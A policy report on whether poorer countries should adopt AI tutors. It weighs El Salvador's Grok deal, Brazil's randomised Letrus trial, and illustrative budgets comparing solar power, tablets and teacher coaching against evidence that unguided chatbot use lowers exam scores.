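A free chatbot removes only a small part of the cost. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a loan of 501 million dollars for lessons, remedial teaching, school internet, working devices and digital platforms. The whole programme will cost 1,065 million dollars, or about 178 million a year from 2026 to 2031, according to *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, a profile from Early Warning System, a service that tracks development loans. If xAI later charged 10 dollars a year for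 each of 500,000 pupils, the fee would add 5 million dollars a year, less than 3% of the programme's yearly cost.

The World Bank will release the loan in stages, as the government shows progress in learning, use of technology and management. Unlike a one-off purchase, this gives the ministry a reason to keep devices working. It also gives the ministry a reason to report good figures, which can be hard to check, as the device audit shows. The bank has published a favourable analysis of the reform's results, though it warned that the pilot schools do not represent the whole system. Because the bank is financing the reform, it is not an independent judge of those results.

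### Brazil's trial of Letrus

Espírito Santo also chose schools that were ready for technology, but it gave the software to only some of them. Vota (2026) reports in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* that the state let economists randomly assign 178 public schools, with about 19,000 final-year pupils, to three groups. One group used Letrus, which marks practice essays and comments on them. Another used Letrus and paid human markers, and the third carried on as before. The pupils were preparing for the ENEM, Brazil's national university admission exam, which includes an essay.

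Schools with few computers could take part because the state sent 8,000 laptops to the 178 schools, an average of 45 each, or one for every two or three final-year pupils. The comparison schools got them too, so the trial measured the effect of the software, unlike Peru's earlier trial, which tested laptops with no tutor on them.

After one school year, both versions of Letrus had raised ENEM essay scores by 0.094 standard deviations. That is about the median for education programmes in poorer countries, and almost twice the median of 0.05 that the economists give for programmes for final-year pupils. The gain is in one essay rather than a whole subject. The trial was big enough to detect it, while the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone could reliably detect only gains more than three times as large.

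The human markers added no measurable benefit. This finding is as useful to a buyer as the average gain, because human marking costs far more per essay than software. A state that bought the version with markers without testing it might have kept paying for them for years. Letrus in 2019 was much more limited than today's chatbots, so markers would probably add even less to current software.

The trial's main weakness is its sample. The state picked the schools from a 2017 survey of how ready they were for online technology. Among the trial schools, 93% had broadband, compared with 80% across the state, and only one was rural. Espírito Santo then bought Letrus for every final-year pupil in its public high schools, so some of those pupils attended schools quite unlike the ones in the trial.

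Like the Letrus schools in Brazil, El Salvador's pilot schools had unusually good connections. In Brazil, the comparison schools had passed the same survey as the Letrus schools, so good connections can't explain why the Letrus schools did better. El Salvador had no such comparison group, so good connections might explain a large part of its result.

### Why governments sign first

A free offer is easy to accept because it can let a ministry skip comparing suppliers and justifying the price, which it normally has to do when it buys software. The company gains users, experience and publicity. xAI ended its announcement by inviting other governments to get in touch, and Musk publicised Kha's remarks about Salvadoran schools. Officials may want the publicity too. Stacy Herbert, who directs El Salvador's National Bitcoin Office, called the country "the World's AI Sandbox" while promoting an AI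 conference, according to Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026).

Donors also affect the timing. The Gates Foundation pledged about 400 million dollars for AI in schools in September 2026, and Bill Gates expects schools and other users to adopt the most promising tools widely within three years. Vota objects that the foundation is spending before it has evidence as good as Brazil's. The foundation has paid for some evidence, including the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone, but that trial was small and lasted eight weeks. A ministry with little money will tend to take up whatever donors offer to fund, even if it would have chosen something else.

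Elections can shorten the timetable further. A 2025 constitutional change moved El Salvador's presidential election forward to early 2027. A government can campaign on 1,000 schools reached and scores like Germany's, but the results of a trial started in 2026 would come after the vote. The agreement may have had nothing to do with the election, but a politician gains little from a trial whose results help a successor. In Peru, the former head of the laptop programme blamed its decline on politicians who dropped their predecessors' projects.

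Many ministries also have no staff who can test a product. The World Bank's *Scaling AI in Education Systems*, which draws on work in Mongolia, describes ministries where several agencies share responsibility for digital systems and money comes project by project, so no single office has the data, budget and authority to run a trial. Espírito Santo got round this by having outside economists run the trial. The state supplied the schools, sent the laptops and accepted the lottery, which a fairly small education department could manage.

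### What the agreements leave open

Google signed a memorandum of understanding with Ghana's education ministry in 2026. In *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* (2026), Boa-Guehe, who handles Google's relations with African governments, says the agreement aims to build "AI fluency" among pupils and teachers. Such memoranda usually record intentions and don't commit either side to pay. Boa-Guehe cites the average gain from the Sierra Leone trial but doesn't mention that every school had monitors or that weaker pupils gained less. Both facts would matter to a ministry planning the same lessons.

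The table sets what xAI and Google published beside terms a ministry could ask for in a contract.

| Question | El Salvador and xAI | Ghana and Google | What a contract could fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price after any free period | Not given | Not given | A maximum price for several years |
| Pupils' data | The project will produce "datasets" | Not given | Who keeps conversations, for how long, and whether the company may train models on them |
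| Language | "Local contexts" | Not given | A minimum score in each language of teaching |
| Leaving the agreement | Not given | Not given | Notice, and a copy of pupils' records in a format other software can read |
| Power, repair and replacement | Not given | Not given | Who pays, and how soon a school gets a working device back |

The price can change quickly. Meta's free replies on WhatsApp, which the Ghanaian tutor Rori depends on, lasted less than two years. Data is a more immediate question for xAI, since its announcement lists data sets among the project's outputs, and conversations with a million children could be valuable for improving Grok. Google also recorded every conversation in its Sierra Leone trial. Language matters more in Ghana, where many pupils speak Twi, Ewe or another Ghanaian language at home, than in El Salvador, where nearly everyone speaks Spanish.

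Estonia and Iceland have kept more distance from their suppliers. Estonia uses a version of ChatGPT made for its secondary schools, and a non-profit foundation, AI Leap, helps manage the programme. AI Leap's chief executive, Ivo Visak, said in a New York Times article republished by NEPC, a US education policy centre, that the tools can be useful but "can do a lot of harm". Iceland began with several hundred teachers, who are trying Gemini or Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Schools that already use two products can drop one fairly easily, whereas El Salvador has asked xAI to help build its national system. Estonia and Iceland also have reliable electricity and plenty of devices, so their agreements, unlike Ghana's, can safely leave out repair and power.

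### Moving fast or testing first

One argument for moving quickly is that pupils learn so little now. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) reports that only 13% of secondary pupils in Peru reach the expected level in mathematics. While a trial runs, pupils outside it get nothing new. AI also changes faster than trials do. A ministry that had waited for a three-year study of GPT-3.5 would now have good evidence about an outdated model. Gates similarly argues that the distance from pilot to wide use "could be much shorter than it was for earlier technologies".

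Vota, who has followed education technology for two decades, answers that governments have skipped that distance rather than shortened it. Peru bought 902,000 laptops, and a trial then found practically no effect on mathematics or language. AI tools may also do harm. IBTimes UK reported that teachers in remote parts of Colombia blamed Meta's chatbots for low marks and failed exams a year after the chatbots arrived, though nobody had measured the effect. Brookings' *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), based on a year-long study, concluded that the risks of generative AI to students currently outweigh the benefits, but that schools, companies and governments can still change this. Its conclusion covers AI in education generally, not tutors with safeguards such as Rori's.

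Which argument is stronger depends largely on what the programme costs. If it costs 10 million dollars a year and has an even chance of bringing benefits worth 20 million a year or doing nothing, delaying it a year for a trial loses 5 million in net benefits on average. Buying it untested and keeping it for five years wastes 25 million on average, so testing first is far better. If the programme costs only 1 million a year, with the same possible benefits, delay loses 9.5 million on average and buying untested wastes 2.5 million, so moving fast is better. These sums leave out the cost of the trial and any harm to pupils.

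In this example, a free chatbot becomes the more expensive programme if schools need new laptops, internet and someone to keep them running. A ministry could therefore move quickly in schools that already have working equipment, as Peru is doing on a small scale. The World Bank's programme there has brought an AI mathematics tutor and a career coach to about 4,500 pupils in 85 schools in Lima.

A government can also test a programme while expanding it. El Salvador can't equip 4,000 schools at once, so some have to wait anyway. If the ministry chose by lottery which schools go first, and tested pupils in both groups before the later schools joined, it would learn what the programme adds without delaying it. To measure Grok's own effect, it could give some of the new schools everything except the chatbot. The 178 schools in Brazil were enough to detect a gain of less than 0.1 SD, and El Salvador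 has to add more schools than that every month.

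## Electricity, teachers or AI tutors: the dispute over what to fund first

People who work on education in poorer countries disagree about whether electricity, teacher coaching or AI should be funded first. A ministry choosing between Grok and Letrus has already decided to spend money on AI, but in a school with no electricity and a hundred pupils per teacher, the same money could pay for solar panels or for someone to visit and coach the teachers.

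### Power first, tutors now, or cheaper programmes

Chukura writes that for years the argument for technology in Africa followed a sequence of infrastructure, then internet, then devices, and software last. Chukura rejects this sequence, which has fewer named defenders than critics, though milder versions do have named support. Olsen and Thomas (2026), in *Will AI in education succeed?*, argue that education technology is a tool that needs a proper support system around it. In TIME Africa's *Beyond the hype*, Anne Makena, who runs Research Alpha, and two researchers from the University of Cape Town argue that technology can't replace reform of the school system, including teacher training.

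The best reason for funding electricity first is that AI tutoring programmes tend to choose schools that already have it. Organisers in Edo, Brazil and El Salvador chose schools partly for their computer rooms or internet connections, and even Malawi's solar-powered tablet trial left out schools with weak roofs or poor access. If such programmes work, pupils in the better-equipped schools pull further ahead. Electricity also lights classrooms, charges teachers' phones and supports later programmes.

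But the sequence is slow. The share of the world's primary schools with electricity rose by about ten percentage points in seven years. At that pace, reaching the remaining 22% would take about fifteen years, and probably much longer in sub-Saharan Africa.

Chukura would therefore deploy AI now, in forms that suit weak infrastructure. GlobeDock Academy in Ethiopia reaches more than 200,000 secondary pupils in 200 towns with an offline platform that uses memory cards where the network fails. Chukura also points to Juza AI, a young Kenyan project that gives schools in three counties an offline tutor that runs on a small, energy-saving machine. FoondaMate, a study tool on WhatsApp and Messenger, helps more than a million students.

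These figures count users, so they don't show that anyone learned more. Weatherall (2026) notes in *Learners in the Age of AI*, a report for EdTech Hub, that many platforms publish such engagement figures instead of test results. Chukura also concedes that the route is uneven. Across Africa, 63% of people live within reach of mobile broadband but don't use it, and the households furthest from a school are the least likely to own a phone.

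A third group would fund cheaper programmes that need no AI. One is structured lesson plans, which give teachers a detailed guide for each lesson, with matching books for pupils and regular visits from a coach. Another is grouping pupils for part of the day by what they can do instead of by grade, an approach often called Teaching at the Right Level, which the Indian charity Pratham developed. The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel, a group of researchers convened by the World Bank, UNICEF and other agencies, rated both approaches "great buys" in 2023. It listed extra inputs supplied on their own, including technology, among its "bad buys".

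Weatherall gives this side another argument. Adaptive software was already promising before the AI surge of 2023, and it works on the same principle as grouping pupils by level. The gains may therefore come mostly from matching lessons to the pupil, which a teacher can also do with a short oral test and chalk. Tutors in Botswana did it by text message and phone call.

The drawback of funding teachers is that they have to change their daily work, and somebody has to keep visiting them. Phone tutoring in Sierra Leone failed when teachers followed a script instead of adjusting to the child. Software adjusts to the child in the same way in every school, as long as it is running.

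### What 100,000 dollars buys

Prices differ so much between countries that the budget below is only an illustration, and all its prices are assumptions. Suppose a charity has 100,000 dollars to spend over five years on primary schools that each have 300 pupils, seven teachers and no electricity.

Solar power for lights and sockets costs 10,000 dollars per school: 8,000 to install and 2,000 for upkeep and a new battery. Shared tablets cost 15,000 dollars, which covers 60 tablets at 120 dollars each (7,200), solar charging (3,000), repairs and replacements (2,800), and a cabinet, training and support visits (2,000). The tablets cost 10 dollars per pupil a year, compared with just under 7 in Malawi's far larger programme.

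A coach who supports 40 teachers for 6,000 dollars a year, including transport, costs about 3.50 dollars per pupil. Printed guides and books add 1.50 dollars, bringing the total to about 5 dollars per pupil a year. Grouping pupils by level also needs coaches and simple materials, so we assume it costs the same.

We assume that tablets, lesson plans and grouping each raise average scores by the usual 0.10 SD a year. Our guess for power alone is 0.02 SD, because it changes teaching very little. Lesson plans pitched at the official grade level probably do less for the weakest third of pupils. Grouping and adaptive tablets probably do more for them, as the weakest readers' results in Sierra Leone's tablet study suggest.

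| Programme | Pupils reached for five years | Gain a year, weakest third (SD) | Gain a year, other pupils (SD) | Learning-adjusted years, all pupils equal | Total if the weakest third count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 380 | 880 |
| Shared tablets with solar charging | 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1,250 | 3,900 |
| Lesson plans with coaching | 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2,500 | 3,800 |
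| Grouping by level with coaching | 4,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 2,500 | 7,800 |

If every pupil's gain counts equally, lesson plans and grouping tie for first place because they cost half as much as tablets. Tablets overtake lesson plans only if a gain for a pupil in the weakest third counts almost five times as much as another pupil's, which is probably more weight than most planners would give it. Grouping beats tablets at any weight because it helps the same pupils at half the price. Tablets would have to produce twice the learning gains to match it.

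Distance affects the ranking more than the weight given to weak pupils' gains does. If bad roads mean a coach can support only 20 teachers, coaching costs 8.50 dollars per pupil. Tablets then overtake lesson plans once a weak pupil's gain counts about one and a half times as much as another's. Grouping stays slightly ahead of tablets, as long as teachers do it. Tablets also cost more to support in remote schools, which narrows their advantage over lesson plans.

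A chatbot like the one in Edo would rank lower if a ministry gave more weight to its weakest pupils, because stronger pupils there gained about three times as much as weaker ones. Some AI tutors widen the gap between pupils and others narrow it, so a ministry that cares about the worst-off has to ask which kind it is buying.

Solar power comes last over five years, but that period is unfairly short for panels that can last twenty. Over twenty years, with the same upkeep, its total rises to about 940 learning-adjusted years, still below the tablets' total. Test scores also leave out most of what electricity is used for, and the money for it need not come from the education budget.

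Tutors can end up in schools with power even when nobody intends it. On the same figures, a school that already has electricity doesn't need the 3,000 dollars for charging, so the charity could give tablets to 2,500 pupils instead of 2,000. A donor who asks for the most pupils per dollar in effect favors the better-equipped schools. A ministry could prevent this by reserving a share of the tablets for schools without power and accepting the higher cost.

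Phone tutoring doesn't fit the table because it lasts only eight weeks. At 11 dollars a child, the same money would pay for one round of tutoring for about 9,000 children.

### Whether waiting is neutral

Weatherall argues that a ministry does not leave things as they are by putting off AI tutoring, because children are already using chatbots outside school, often without their parents' knowledge. Technology entrepreneurs told EdTech Hub that they were surprised to find high-school pupils in rural Bangalore doing their homework with ChatGPT.

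An October 2026 report from Oxford University Press provides similar evidence. Two-thirds of the school learners it surveyed in four countries use AI chatbots to prepare for exams, according to *Two in Three Learners Use AI Chatbots to Prepare for Exams* (Whitehead, 2026). South Africa had the widest device gap of the four. Preparing could mean anything from asking one question the night before to practising for weeks, so the figure is a better guide to how common chatbots are than to how much pupils rely on them.

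Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI Future Is Leaving Millions Behind* that low computer ownership and uneven digital skills still shut many people in the country out of AI altogether. Many younger pupils there also couldn't use a text chatbot if they had one. Makena and colleagues write that over 80% of Grade 4 learners can't read for meaning.

Some people conclude that schools should bring chatbots into lessons at once. Botha (2026), in *AI in education*, argues that a ban only leads pupils to use AI in secret, while using it in class can benefit pupils from rich and poor homes alike. This is a sound argument against bans but a weaker one for buying a tutor, because a pupil who uses a maths tutor for two hours a week at school can still use ChatGPT to do the evening's homework.

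Waiting also means missed learning, and how much depends on what happens to the money. On the figures above, tablets produce about 250 learning-adjusted years of schooling a year, so leaving the money in the bank for two years loses 500. Spending it on grouping pupils by level for those two years gains about 1,000. If the price of the tablet programme then fell by a quarter, the original sum would buy about 420 more learning-adjusted years than it does today, though many of today's pupils would have left and other children would benefit instead.

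A ministry can reasonably wait for better or cheaper AI tutors if it funds something else in the meantime. Where most pupils have phones, it also has to address home use.

### What unguided chatbots do to exam scores

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a randomised trial in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in Grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute maths practice sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a chatbot that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The third had only textbooks and notes.

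Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the guided one, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the paper. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had never had a chatbot. If the textbook group averaged 50 marks out of 100, the ordinary chatbot group would have averaged about 41.

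Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". The guided version largely avoided the loss in learning. This is reassuring about safety, but it doesn't mean pupils learned more than they would have from a textbook, even though their practice scores were much higher.

A much larger study in China, Strömberg, Lei and Wu's *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), looked at what pupils do on their own, following 26,811 pupils in Grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Reported AI use in the county rose from almost nothing to about 80%, with a jump when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Because pupils started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare how marks changed for those who had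 begun and those who had not.

After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and homework time fell from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months, and scores fell by 18% in the high-school entrance exam and 24% in the college entrance exam. About 80% of AI users finished their homework very quickly and got very high marks, which suggests that the chatbot was doing the work. These pupils suffered most of the losses. Strömberg and colleagues report that users who kept spending normal time on homework lost little. The losses were larger for boys, high achievers and younger pupils.

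In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, puts the fall in monthly exam scores at 1.4 standard deviations. He compares this with the gain of 0.31 standard deviations in Edo and warns that the harm from uncontrolled AI use could outweigh the benefits of carefully designed tutors.

The direction of that result is believable, but the exact size of the loss is much less so. If a pupil gains 0.8 SD in a good year, learning nothing for five months would set them back by only about 0.33 SD. Monthly exams test recent lessons, so scores on them may fall much faster than general ability, but the drop in the entrance exams is harder to explain that way. Demombynes raises the possibility that something else, such as parents leaving to work in another region, pushed some pupils towards AI and also lowered their marks. He expects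 any such effect to be small, because pupils who don't use AI almost never fall by 20%.

Unguided use of AI doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly chose who could use AI. Those allowed to use it scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher on one a week later, both taken without AI. Students who mostly asked the chatbot to explain things kept their advantage, while those who had it write the essay lost theirs.

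The most likely reason the results in China differ from those of the American experiment is the time students spent working. The undergraduates worked in a supervised room with a time limit, so the chatbot changed how they spent their half-hour more than how long they worked. The Chinese pupils were at home and could stop as soon as they finished their homework. Undergraduates at a selective American college may also be better than thirteen-year-olds at using a chatbot to learn.

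*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in a university-level course on writing mathematical proofs, students with earlier access to AI got better homework marks but did no better on the next exam. When AI use was later left up to the students, those with less confidence in their own ability used it more, and heavier chatbot use was associated with lower exam scores. The researchers advise against open-ended chatbots as tutors and prefer tools that comment on a student's own attempt.

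*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils tutored with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The trial is small, and Google and Eedi have a stake in the product. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* covers disadvantaged students whose AI mentor could discuss study strategies but was not allowed to supply answers, and concludes that such limits help students manage their own learning.

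Lessons on how to use a chatbot may help too, and they need far less equipment than an AI tutor. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports that 15-year-olds did worse in the international PISA test where chatbots wrote their essays, unless lessons had taught them to check the result. This compares pupils who had made different choices, so it can't prove that the lessons caused the difference. Brookings' *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* recommends tools that "teach, not tell" and new ways to finance access for poorer pupils. William Penuel, who reviewed the report for NEPC's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), found it useful for anticipating harms but weak on how to change course.

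These findings make the device gap that Oxford University Press found harder to interpret. A pupil without a phone may learn more than a classmate who uses one to avoid homework, but falls behind a classmate who uses one to get a patient explanation of fractions. Handing out devices without teaching pupils how to use them could therefore close the gap in access but leave poorer pupils worse off. No trial has yet shown that a guided tutor at school changes how pupils use chatbots at home, and a ministry would need that evidence before buying a tutor for that purpose.

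### A machine for the poor and a teacher for the rich

In 2023 Michael Trucano, a specialist in education technology, described a possible new digital divide in which rich children would have AI and teachers to help them use it, while "poor kids just have access to the technology". Vosloo (2025) returned to the idea in *Is Artificial Intelligence Exacerbating the Third Digital Divide in Educational Technology?* Weatherall reports that experts consulted by Brookings shared the worry.

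Supporters of AI tutors usually reply that poor children are not being offered a teacher instead. In Malawi, which is short of teachers, tablet lessons are added to the existing timetable. Hiring enough teachers is expensive. If a teacher costs 2,000 dollars a year, 100,000 dollars would pay for ten teachers for five years. Placing one in each of ten schools would cut the average class from 43 pupils to 38, which is welcome but would not give anyone individual attention.

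This reply holds only while AI tutors supplement teachers. A finance ministry could later use the tablets to justify leaving teaching posts empty, and the children in those schools would then have what Trucano feared. A government can guard against this by publishing the number of teachers as well as tablets in tutored schools. It also has a practical reason to keep teachers involved. Weatherall cites research from Kenya and India in which their involvement was essential to the success of adaptive software.

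A related objection is that learning is social. The education scholar Paul Prinsloo, whom Weatherall quotes, argues that personalised learning treats the pupil as a "disembodied individual-without-others". This criticism applies better to a child alone with a tablet than to the pairs who shared a chatbot in Edo and Sierra Leone. Grouping by level also has the advantage of keeping children working together with a teacher.

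### Foreign companies and foreign languages

Matjie, Nethavhani and Matlakala (2026) argue in *AI and the Digital Divide in Education* that AI tutors give some pupils an unfair advantage because of the tutors' languages, biased algorithms, and cultural mismatches between developers and users. They want developers to involve local communities and support local languages. Weatherall cites stronger criticism that compares imported AI products with colonial extraction, since pupils provide the data while companies abroad keep the value.

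Defenders can point to tutors built for local pupils, such as Malawi's Chichewa lessons and Uganda's Arapai. Schools in poorer countries have also long depended on foreign donors and publishers. But a school can keep using its textbooks after the publisher raises the price, whereas it can suddenly lose a chatbot that runs on a company's server. Arapai uses a Google language model, but schools that have installed it can keep using it regardless of what Google does.

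Language problems are harder to fix than ownership problems. The open models that run on cheap devices do far worse in Yoruba than in English, and a contract can set a minimum standard but can't supply missing training data. Until the models improve, a pupil who speaks a smaller language at home may learn more from a teacher who shares it. Schools could also use prepared lessons in that language, which people can write and check in advance.

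### Pilots that end

Makena and colleagues write of "years of costly pilots, abandoned platforms" and point out that a tablet full of apps is of little use if nobody nearby can repair it. As a better design, they offer Luma Learn, a WhatsApp literacy tutor that also supplied the article's pictures, though they accept that it still needs independent evaluation. Chukura, who is much keener on rapid deployment, also describes pilots that raise hopes in a district and then fade when the coaching and the budget stop.

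Pilots provide evidence for other schools only if they measure learning and publish the results. Many do neither, which weakens the argument that some schools have to go first to produce evidence. When a pilot ends quietly, its developers keep what they learned, while the school is left with dead batteries, a locked cabinet and a timetable it has to rebuild. Ben Williamson, a critic of the rush to adopt AI whom Weatherall cites, calls such classrooms "live AI test sites".

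Donors could set aside money at the start to keep the tablets working for two years after a project ends. In the budget above, repairs, replacements and support cost about 960 dollars per school a year. Covering two more years of these costs would raise the cost per school by 13%, so the 100,000 dollars would reach about 1,770 pupils instead of 2,000. Each school would then have two years to find another source of money or return the tablets in working order.

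Programmes without AI may not last either. Solar systems need new batteries, and teachers may drop grouping pupils by level when the coach stops visiting. But teachers who have learned to test a child's reading in two minutes can keep doing it without a grant, and they have no equipment to return.
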